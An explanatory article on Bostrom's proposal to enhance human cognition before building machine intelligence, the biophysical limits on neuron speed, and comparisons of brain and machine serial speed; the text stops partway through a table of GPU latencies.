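# Enhancing Human Cognition First as a Route to Machine Intelligence, and the Speed Limits of Biological Neurons

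## The proposal to enhance people first, and the routes it competes with

Enhancement first is the proposal to raise human cognitive ability before building machine intelligence, so that more capable people build and oversee it. The means would be biological, chiefly selecting or editing genes, though drugs and brain implants are also candidates. The proposal is part of a wider debate about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest, and how it might arise. The proposal's best-known statement is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Much of the argument since then has been about how far biology can raise human ability, given that nerve cells are slow compared with transistors, and whether it could do so soon enough to matter.

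### Bostrom's statement of the proposal

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom compared several ways of reaching human-level machine intelligence. He did not know which would succeed first, so he judged them largely by how well the builders would understand what they had built. A top-down mathematical approach did well because it would force programmers to understand what they were doing. Brute-force methods, such as genetic algorithms that breed and select programs on a huge scale, did badly because heavy computing could replace insight. He had the same complaint about "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some principles from the brain without copying it faithfully. He suggested that the most attractive path might be an indirect one, in which humanity would first enhance its own biological cognition through genetic engineering and create new institutions to improve collective intelligence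 and wisdom.

Bostrom did not expect enhancement to keep people level with machines. He wrote that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain, which does much of the work of perception and reasoning), however enhanced. He also thought enhancement "would hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

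Bostrom was proposing to accept less time before the transition in exchange for having more competent people in charge of it. He judged the trade beneficial "on balance" but offered no calculation. The trade works only if the added competence helps with controlling machines more than the lost time hurts, and if the enhanced people are grown up and working before somebody else builds the machines in the ordinary way. The article quoted a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, with a warning that the true date could be much sooner or very much later. Bostrom also wanted some of his generation's best mathematicians to start on the control problem without waiting. That problem is how to ensure that superintelligent agents would be safe and beneficial.

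### Five routes to superintelligence

The book discusses biological enhancement alongside four other routes. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the notes of an online group that worked through the book in 2014, lists all five. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams with commentary from the same year, shows how far Bostrom thought most of them could go.

| Route | What it consists of | How far Bostrom thought it could go |
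|---|---|---|
| Software AI | Programs that learn and reason, either designed from scratch or with principles borrowed from the brain | Full superintelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | Software that reproduces the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail | Full superintelligence |
| Biological enhancement | Changes to the human brain itself, mainly through genes | A weak form on its own |
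| Brain-computer interfaces | Devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both | Unlikely to reach it |
| Networks and organisations | Better links among people, and between people and machines | Perhaps a collective form |

According to *SRG 4*, the reading group's notes on the biological chapter, the book allows that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Such a population would be "weak" only in comparison with what Bostrom expected of machines. His doubts about interfaces were more practical: surgery carries health risks, the eyes and ears already take in information at a rate that an implant would struggle to beat, and the rate of input is probably not the bottleneck in human thinking.

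Emulation requires little theory compared with software AI. In the procedure Bostrom describes in The Conversation, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections, and a supercomputer would run the resulting map together with models of each type of neuron. This would require far better instruments than existed when he wrote, but no deep new understanding of thought. Bostrom also expected the work to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone.

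Expert opinion from the period helps little in ranking enhancement against its rivals. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, but the list of answers covered only synthetic AI and imitation of the brain, not enhancement. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that none of the respondents among the hundred most cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

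The book treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence that at least one will succeed. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there are not many paths and that they are not independent. Bostrom's account supports the second objection. In *A Visualization*, arrows run from biological enhancement, and from networks and organisations, to software AI and emulation, because more capable people and better institutions would speed up both. Enhancement is therefore more a longer route to software AI than a rival to it, which is what Bostrom meant by calling it indirect.

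### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An intellect can outdo a human one in more than one way, and biology does not offer all of them equally. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on the next chapter, gives Bostrom's three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group or mind. It gains from more members or from better organisation.
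- Quality superintelligence handles intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, without necessarily being faster at the things they can. The gap between humans and other animals gives the idea.

Bostrom expected any of the three to be able to build the others in time, so their "indirect reach" is the same. Their direct reach differs depending on whether a task is serial or parallel. Each step of a serial task needs the result of the step before, while the steps of a parallel task are independent, so many workers can do them at once. In *Superintelligence 5*'s example of looking up a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

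Computer scientists express the limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel on *N* workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

If nine tenths of a task can be done in parallel, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times faster than one, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times faster. The speed of the remaining tenth depends on serial speed, the number of dependent steps a system completes per second.

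Biological enhancement would mostly improve the quality of thinking, and it would add some collective ability if it produced many able people. It would do little to increase the speed of thinking, because an enhanced brain still relies on neurons.

People disagree about how much a larger supply of able people would achieve. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed, from four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way scientific results are organised and spread. On that view, the number of geniuses hardly matters. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the problems had simply become harder. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake on a substrate and a few wires, but within some years a publishable result required a stack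 of several clean layers, with wires in exact positions and the substrate destroyed afterwards. The count is weak evidence, since a list of great advances has room for only so many entries per century, however many people are at work. If problems keep getting harder, able people become more valuable, which favours enhancement, but if organisation is the bottleneck, the money for genetic enhancement would do more good if spent on institutions.

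### From Ashby to Vinge

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) began with the worry that society faced problems beyond its understanding. Test results showed few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200, so instead of looking for a genius, Ashby turned to the history of muscle power. He supposed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves. He called such plans "misdirected" because the real gain came when James Watt's steam engine drew on power from outside the body. A modern workman commands ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby wrote that amplifying thought by the same ratio would give the user an IQ of a million.

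Ashby's design rested on the claim that solving a problem is a matter of selection. Random processes easily produce possible answers, and the hard part is picking the right one. A person can pick a device that then does most of the picking. In Ashby's example, a man chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, a selection of one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). Ashby had also built a working illustration called the Homeostat. Its four interacting boxes ran through random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until their needles came to rest at the centre.

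So Ashby's founding text on amplifying intelligence contains an argument against enhancing people first. Bostrom agreed with Ashby that machines have greater potential than the human brain. Ashby thought that people who were "quite averagely human" could build a machine that surpassed them. Bostrom did not dispute this, but he preferred that people be enhanced first.

The next two contributions were limited to tools. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and that the partnership would think as no human brain had thought. Douglas Engelbart published a report on augmenting human intellect in 1962. His centre at what is now SRI International later built the oN-Line System, an early platform for hypertext and shared work. *Intelligence Amplification*, an overview from the engineers'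 professional body IEEE, adds that the centre developed ways of organising people alongside the software, based on the view that tools alone do not make a group more intelligent.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. A commenter on *SRG 4* applied the argument to people: improving people is also an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce still better people. Other readers found this logic about as good as the original and pointed to gaps. Someone far more intelligent than any known genius would still not have time to become expert in every field. Being far more intelligent than the rest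 of one's species also may not be enough for the next step, since a wasp that outthinks all other wasps still cannot build a simple computer. Improving people has the further disadvantage that each round must wait for a child to grow up, unless the improvement works on adults.

In the 1993 essay that spread the phrase "technological singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named four possible sources of superhuman intelligence: computers, networks that "wake up", very close human-computer interfaces and the biological improvement of the human mind. Bostrom's list has the same four, plus emulation.

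In this history, "amplification" refers to two different undertakings. The IEEE definition covers information technology that extends a person's abilities while the person still does the thinking, and removing the software leaves the brain as it was. The enhancement-first proposal concerns the brain itself, so an enhanced person keeps the advantage with no equipment at hand. Implants can belong to either category. An implant that only carries commands to an outside computer is a tool, while one that alters how neurons process signals changes the brain.

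### Neurons, IQ and computing power

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to further synapses, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that slightly changes the next cell's voltage. A thought that needs many dependent steps requires many repetitions of this cycle.

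IQ tests sample reasoning, vocabulary, memory and similar abilities, and compare a person's result with those of others of the same age. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), its unit of spread, of 15 points. A score is a rank turned into a number. It does not measure an amount of intelligence, so nobody with an IQ of 160 is twice as intelligent as somebody with 80, and Ashby's IQ of a million is a figure of speech. If scores follow the normal curve exactly, the rarity of a given level follows by arithmetic:

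| Level | IQ | People at or above it | Expected number among 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in about 740 | about 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in about 32,000 | about 260,000 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in about 780 billion | 0.01 |

An IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in 76 billion, so the empty stretch that Ashby saw on his chart is due as much to how the scale works as to any ceiling on human ability. A level of +7 SD is an extrapolation that no test could check, because there is no group of people to rank against. A modest average gain could still matter because of the shape of the same curve. If everyone gained one SD, people above today's 145 would become about 17 times as common, and those above 160 about 43 times.

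The abilities of such people are less certain than their number. *SRG 4* cites work by Robertson and colleagues in which test performance still predicted differences in career outcomes within the top 1% of quantitative ability. The same notes leave open how much better someone with an IQ of 150 is than someone with 120 at programming or genetics, and whether people with higher IQs are better at avoiding catastrophic errors. The proposal to enhance people first depends at least as much on their ability to avoid such errors as on their technical skill.

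Machine computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers stored with a movable decimal point) completed per second. Comparable figures for brains are estimates. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses each, by 100 signals per second and by 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He said the true value might be much lower, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had scaled up from the computing needed to match the retina and arrived at 10¹⁴. Both figures measure the brain's total operations per second rather than its serial speed. The higher estimate assumes about 500 trillion synapses working in parallel, each passing about 100 signals per second, and this parallelism doesn't speed up a chain of steps in which each depends on the one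 before.

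## What limits the speed of a biological neuron

How fast a brain can run a chain of dependent steps depends on how long one neuron takes to pass a signal to the next. This can take one or two milliseconds between close neighbours and a few hundred between distant cells connected only by a thin fibre. The delay comes from charging the cell, travel along the axon and the chemistry of the synapse, in proportions quite different from what popular accounts suggest.

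### One signal, stage by stage

These are usual ranges for a mammal at body temperature:

| Stage | Typical time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summing the input | 1–20 ms | Charging of the membrane |
| Spike | 0.3–1 ms | Sodium and potassium channels opening and closing |
| Recovery | about 1 ms, then several ms of reduced sensitivity | Sodium channels resetting |
| Travel along the axon | under 1 ms to tens of ms, sometimes more | Length, thickness and insulation of the fibre |
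| Crossing the synapse | 0.15–0.5 ms | Calcium channels opening and transmitter release |

The first stage is often the slowest. A neuron's membrane is a thin fatty layer that separates charges, so it behaves like a capacitor, and the channels that let ions leak through it behave like a resistor. Current from a synapse therefore raises the voltage gradually. The membrane time constant, τ = *RC*, is the time the voltage takes to get about 63% of the way to its final value. A square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad and, in a resting cortical cell, a resistance of about 10,000 to 20,000 ohms, so τ is about 10 to 20 milliseconds.

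This doesn't mean that every cell waits that long before firing. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by *V*∞ above rest, and the cell fires at *V*th above rest, the wait is

*t* = τ ln( *V*∞ / (*V*∞ − *V*th) ).

An input twice the minimum needed to reach threshold brings the cell to threshold in 0.69τ, or 7 to 14 milliseconds. An input ten times the minimum takes only about a tenth of τ, or 1 to 2 milliseconds. Many synapses firing together can therefore make a slow membrane respond quickly.

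At threshold, sodium channels, which are proteins that change shape when the voltage rises, open within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage further, which opens more channels. The sodium channels then shut, potassium channels open, and the outflow of potassium brings the voltage back down. In *Timing constraints of action potential evoked Ca2+ current and transmitter release*, Chao and Yang (2019) recorded spikes at the calyx of Held, a giant synapse that mice use to locate sounds. The spikes lasted 0.41 milliseconds at half their height in animals too young to hear, and 0.27 milliseconds in older ones, whose terminals have more sodium and potassium channels.

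A neuron's sodium channels cannot open again for about a millisecond after a spike. This refractory period limits the neuron, in theory, to about 1,000 spikes per second. Fast cells, such as some inhibitory neurons in the cortex, reach several hundred.

When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it opens calcium channels. Chao and Yang found that calcium enters mainly while the spike is falling. The calcium makes vesicles, small packets of transmitter, fuse with the membrane and release their contents into the cleft, the gap between the two cells. Synaptic delay is the interval between the peak of the arriving spike and the start of the response in the next cell. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* puts it at 150 to 500 microseconds for mammalian synapses at body temperature.

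That is the delay before the first response, and release can go on for longer. In *Modelling Vesicular Release at Hippocampal Synapses*, a computer model of a smaller and more typical synapse, release peaked about 3 milliseconds after the start of the spike, mostly because of the wait for calcium channels to open. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* directly measured the full delay between a spike in one cell and a spike in its partner. It averaged 1.41 milliseconds at 36 °C, including travel, synaptic delay and summing. That is close to the best case, since cells whose spikes follow one another so reliably must be strongly connected.

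### Is diffusion the bottleneck?

One popular explanation of why neurons are slow is that they depend on diffusion, the random wandering of molecules in water. Transmitter does cross the cleft by diffusion, so the claim is easy to test. The typical time for a molecule to diffuse a distance *x* in one direction is

*t* ≈ *x*² / 2*D*,

where *D* is its diffusion coefficient. Zheng, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale diffusion in the synaptic cleft and beyond*, measured how much the cleft slows a small molecule. They filled the spaces in slices of brain tissue with a fluorescent dye, excited it with polarised laser light and timed how quickly the glow lost its polarisation as the dye molecules tumbled. The dye moved at 54% of its speed in open fluid. Applied to glutamate, the commonest excitatory transmitter, the same slowing gives a *D* of about 0.46 square micrometres per millisecond.

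For a cleft of 20 nanometres, *t* is then (0.02)² / (2 × 0.46), or 0.0004 milliseconds. That is less than half a microsecond and at most 0.3% of the synaptic delay. The figure relies on a dye as a substitute for glutamate and on giant synapses as a substitute for ordinary ones, but neither substitution matters much here. *Synaptic Efficacy as a Function of Ionotropic Receptor Distribution* gives a range of 0.2 to 1 for theoretical values of *D*, and even the lowest gives a crossing time of only 1 microsecond. Spreading sideways from the centre of a synapse to its edge, 100 to 150 nanometres away, takes about 5 to 12 microseconds. Nearly all of the synaptic delay comes from proteins changing shape and vesicles fusing.

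Diffusion is too slow to carry signals over long distances because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. A glutamate molecule in open fluid would need about five months to diffuse 15 centimetres. Axons instead carry signals as changes in voltage. Sodium ions cross a membrane a few nanometres thick, and their charge pushes on ions further along the axon, so the next stretch of membrane reaches threshold long before those sodium ions could get there. Signals still travel much more slowly than in a wire because the salty fluid in an axon conducts tens of millions of times less well than copper, and because each stretch of membrane has to charge up and open its channels.

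### Why most neurons are silent most of the time

Few cortical neurons fire near their maximum rate for long, because spikes use a lot of energy. After each spike, pumps in the membrane use ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, to push sodium out and bring potassium back in. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up the standard energy budget for the grey matter of rodents, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and their local connections. They assumed an average of 4 spikes per second. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, 47% of the energy in that budget went on spikes and 34% on the currents that spikes cause in the receiving cells.

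Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the budget to people and turned the question round, asking how much firing the human cortex can afford. He estimated that one spike costs 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP, about half of it in the receiving cells and a third along the axon. The rest is accounting:

1. Brain scans of glucose use imply that the cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
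2. About half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, runs the sodium and potassium pumps.
3. Holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage uses 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
4. Each spike needs 2.2 × 10⁹ for pumping, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so the average neuron can afford 0.16 spikes per second.

That average is one spike every six seconds. When Lennie set every uncertain value to minimize the energy used per spike, the average rose only to 0.94 per second. Individual cells can still fire fast for a while, and he cites rates of up to 100 spikes per second in monkeys performing a task. But if ten spikes in 200 milliseconds count as a strong signal, the energy supply allows only 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, with all the others silent.

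Later work has lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had relied on data from the squid's giant axon, in which the sodium and potassium currents overlap and partly cancel out. In mammals they overlap much less, and *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, another review, puts the sodium entry at only 25% above the theoretical minimum. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives a revised budget in which spikes use 22% of the energy and the receiving cells about half. But even if conducting a spike used no energy, Lennie's average for the human cortex would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.27 spikes per second.

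Electrode recordings usually give higher figures. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites means of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, notes that electrodes mostly detect cells that are firing, and that around 90% of neurons may fire too rarely to be noticed. It thinks the cortical average is unlikely to be much above one spike per second. But its low figure of 0.16 comes from the energy budget, so it isn't an independent check on Lennie's estimate.

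The average firing rate is a poor measure of serial speed. A cell that fires once every six seconds on average can still respond within milliseconds of receiving input. The energy budget instead limits how many cells can fire at the same time.

### Why axons are neither thicker nor thinner

Axons come in two main kinds. In a bare, unmyelinated axon, the spike has to regenerate at every point. A myelinated axon is wrapped in fatty insulation with small gaps, and the spike regenerates only at the gaps.

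Thickness helps both kinds, but not equally. In a bare axon, the distance over which a voltage change spreads before it fades grows with the square root of the diameter, while the time needed to charge each patch of membrane stays the same. Conduction velocity therefore grows roughly with the square root of diameter. In a myelinated axon, the gaps lie further apart in proportion to the diameter, and the delay at each gap is roughly constant, so velocity grows roughly in line with diameter. A common rule of thumb is 6 metres per second for each micrometre of thickness. These are the times to cover 15 centimetres, a little less than the length of a human brain:

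| Path | Speed | Time for 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin unmyelinated axon | 0.5 m/s | 300 ms |
| Myelinated axon, about 1.7 µm thick | 10 m/s | 15 ms |
| Myelinated axon, about 17 µm thick | 100 m/s | 1.5 ms |
| Optical fibre | 200,000,000 m/s | 0.75 nanoseconds |

Some axons conduct at 100 metres per second, mainly in the nerves to and from the muscles. The brain cannot use them everywhere because they take up too much room. For a given length, an axon's volume grows with the square of its diameter. Doubling the speed of a myelinated axon requires twice the diameter, which quadruples its volume. An unmyelinated axon needs four times the diameter for the same gain, and so sixteen times the volume.

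The extra volume also pushes everything further apart. Suppose that myelinated fibres fill 40% of a brain and that all of them double in thickness. If *V* is the new volume relative to the old, distances grow as *V*^(1/3), and the fibres have to lengthen to match:

*V* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 × *V*^(1/3).

The solution is *V* ≈ 2.9, so the brain nearly triples in size, distances grow by 42%, and the delay falls by 29% instead of 50%.

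The alternative is thinner axons, which would let neurons sit closer together, but noise limits how thin they can be. Heat makes ion channels open at random. A single open channel makes no difference in a thick axon, but a thin axon has a much higher electrical resistance, so the same current changes its voltage much more. Resistance is proportional to the diameter to the power −3/2, so an axon ten times thinner has about 32 times the resistance. In simulations by Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005), a single sodium channel in an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres could open its neighbours and start a spike without any input. The rate of these false spikes rose steeply as axons got thinner. The thinnest axons that anatomists find are also about 0.1 micrometres across.

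Cortical axons average 0.3 micrometres in Lennie's figures, which leaves little room for thinner ones. In the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, conduction was reliable only above 0.5 micrometres, although timing jitter was slight, about 0.1 milliseconds over half a millimetre. Adding channels is an inefficient way to reduce noise. According to *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, noise falls only with the square root of their number, so making a signal twice as clear takes four times as many channels, plus the pumps and energy to support them.

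This is also why larger brains tend to be slower. If a brain doubles in volume, with twice the neurons and twice as many long axons, each long axon has to be 26% longer. To keep the delay unchanged, it would also have to be 26% thicker, which together would double its volume. With twice as many long axons, the wiring would then need four times the space in a brain only twice as big, so the brain has to compromise, partly by losing speed. The same applies to local wiring. Lennie notes that axons and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input, get longer in bigger brains without getting thicker. The average human cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of local axon, 2.5 times as much as a rodent's, and each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as in a rat. Enlarging the brain to raise intelligence would therefore add neurons but lose some speed.

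### A hundred steps

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman used these timings to estimate how many steps the brain can take to recognise a face or name an object. People can do either in about half a second. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to take in its input and respond, that leaves time for only about a hundred steps, one after another. A conventional program for the same job might take millions, so the brain can't be running such a program and must be doing a great deal at each step.

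The limit would be about 350 steps in half a second at 1.4 milliseconds per hop and 50 at 10 milliseconds, but the exact number isn't important. Millions of neurons can take part in each step, and the argument doesn't restrict how much happens within one. It applies best to quick acts of recognition. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for about 700,000 steps at 5 milliseconds each, and can keep intermediate results on paper. Working longer allows more steps, but the serial speed stays at about 200 steps per second.

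### Ten bits per second

We can also judge the speed of a brain by measuring what the person does rather than what the neurons do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected such measurements from almost a century of research and put the human rate at about 10 bits per second.

Their method comes from information theory. The uncertainty about which action *a* a person will take next is the entropy, *H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*). Some of that variation is noise that makes no difference to the task, so they subtract the entropy that remains once the task and the person's earlier actions, the context *C*, are known:

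*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*).

A very good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing among that many takes about 10 bits.

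Slow fingers aren't the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise his, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement involved. Other tasks in the survey spread out more than the headline suggests:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
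| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Top-level Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister care more about how much faster the senses take in information. The 6 million cone cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, so only about one bit in a hundred million affects what a person does.

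Part of the disagreement over the figure comes from how bits are counted. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts conscious report at a few hundred bits per second and silent reading at 190. The reading figure is based on 8 bits per character, as in a computer file. At the 1 bit per character that Zheng and Meister use, the same reader takes in about 24 bits per second.

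The more serious objection is that the survey leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a published comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for this kind of control, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Standing up or recovering from a stumble involves a constant stream of fine corrections. Britton Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", however, and those are the tasks that matter for designing machines.

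Zheng and Meister also consider whether information enters the brain unnoticed. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop a visual cortex that reflects their surroundings, but narrowing from all orientations to a 40-degree range amounts to only about 2 bits of learning. They are skeptical of photographic memory, since anyone who had it should win every memory contest. One published case, of a woman who seemed to combine two dot patterns seen on different days, would imply a rate of 100 bits per second, but nobody has reported another case like it.

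Output in bits per second is a poor measure of thinking. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces about 5 bits in 600 seconds, less than a hundredth of a bit per second, while doing some of the hardest thinking people do. The rate measures how fast people make decisions, not how much work goes into each one. An enhanced person might produce the same 10 bits per second as anyone else and make far better moves.

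The figure is low because people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine moves one after another. Slow neurons don't explain it. Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical cell firing a few times a second transmits roughly as much as the whole person. (At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, it would transmit a third of a bit per second, so the comparison holds only for active cells.) A shortage of neurons doesn't explain it either, since one realistic model of a simple decision needs just 2,000. Nobody knows why people are limited to one line of thought when they have billions of neurons. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

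### What genes and drugs could change

Warming the brain would speed up almost every stage. In *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*, the spike-to-spike interval fell from 1.76 milliseconds at 30 °C to 1.41 at 36 °C, a drop of nearly 4% per degree. If the trend continued above normal body temperature, a permanent fever of 2 °C would shorten the interval by about 7%, too little to justify the fever.

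Drugs offer little help in speeding up healthy neurons. Some potassium-channel blockers help people with multiple sclerosis by restoring conduction in axons that have lost their myelin, but high doses cause seizures. Chao and Yang's experiments suggest why such drugs are risky. When they partly blocked the potassium channels at the calyx of Held, spikes became wider and transmitter came out earlier relative to the spike's fall, but the response in the next cell also grew drastically.

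Under the same assumptions, genes that thickened myelinated axons by 10% would shorten travel times by about 6% and make the brain 10% larger. Energy is a less rigid limit than it was for our ancestors. By Lennie's figures, a tenfold rise in average firing, to 1.6 spikes per second, would slightly more than double the cortex's energy use. The cortex uses about 9% of the body's energy, so the person would need only about 10% more food, provided the blood supply could deliver the fuel and carry away the heat. The extra firing would let the brain do more in parallel, but each step would be as slow as before.

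The largest gain would come from redesigning the membrane. If a neuron had twice as many leak channels and twice the synaptic current, τ would halve and the final voltage would stay the same, so the cell would sum the same inputs in half the time. Doubling the leak would double the energy neurons use to maintain their resting voltage, which is now 28% of the cortex's energy use, and doubling the synaptic current would add about 7%. The cortex would need roughly a third more energy in total, or 3% more food for the person. Voltages from distant branches would also fade sooner on their way in, so the dendrites would need redesigning too. No known human gene variant does anything like this, and embryo selection can only pick from existing variants.

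Even this redesign would help most over short distances, because Amdahl's law applies to neurons too. If a neuron takes 10 milliseconds to sum its input and the signal then takes 15 to cross the brain, halving the summing time cuts the total from 25 milliseconds to 20. A chain of such steps would run at 50 steps per second instead of 40.

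## Whether machines think faster than brains

The AI models of 2026 produce text tens or hundreds of times faster than people can. This is a much smaller advantage than their hardware has, since a transistor switches millions of times faster than a neuron fires. Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge the machines that exist or those that somebody could build from the same transistors.

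### From clock rates to a 10,000-fold speed-up

Bostrom made the standard comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron's peak rate is about 200 spikes per second (200 hertz), and a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second (2 gigahertz):

(2 × 10⁹) / 200 = 10⁷.

Biological neurons are seven orders of magnitude slower than modern microprocessors. Bostrom concluded that the brain therefore has to rely on massive parallelism and cannot quickly run the many useful algorithms that need a long sequence of steps. He did not say that a machine would think ten million times faster.

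He compared signal speeds in the same way. He assumed that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. If signals travel at 120 metres per second, as in the fastest axons, the system can be at most 60 centimetres across. With light in optical fibre, it could be about 1,000 kilometres across.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They took 1 billion switchings per second for a transistor and 100 spikes per second for a fast neuron, and allowed 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike:

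10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10⁴.

A machine could then do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person. The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the allowance of 1,000 operations per spike by supposing that hundreds of transistors hold the state of one neuron, and that they have to change 1,000 times in a row for each spike because 999 interactions along the way alter the spike's strength. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this very generous. The 1,000 operations happen in sequence, and the total could be far larger if enough transistors worked side by side. Critics who read 1,000 as the total can easily attack the estimate, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has thousands of logic gates.

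The calculation also depends on several assumptions that the formula leaves out:

- The peak firing rate stands for the brain's serial speed. This does little harm. For a brain that takes 5 milliseconds per step, or 200 steps per second, the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and at 1.4 milliseconds per step it would fall to 1,400.
- A thousand operations in sequence are enough. The allowance covers the passage of a spike but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a figure for that, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.
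- Every neuron has its own circuit. If one circuit has to take turns simulating a million neurons, the machine runs a million times slower.
- Moving data between circuits takes no time.
- Somebody knows which computations to run. No clock rate helps with that.

### A clock cycle is not a thought

The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* attacks the comparison at the machine's end. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. A GPU does have a clock that ticks about a billion times per second, but no useful piece of work finishes in one tick. The essay gives latencies, the delays before a result is ready, for Nvidia's A100, which runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz:

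| Operation on an A100 | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 1 | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| Access to the nearest on-chip memory (L1 cache) | about 30 | 21 nanoseconds |
| Access to the larger on-chip memory (L2 cache) | 200–350 | 140–250 nanoseconds |
| The quickest possible matrix multiplication | about 6,300 | 4.5 microseconds |
| A matrix multiplication that keeps the chip busy | about 140,000 | 100 microseconds |

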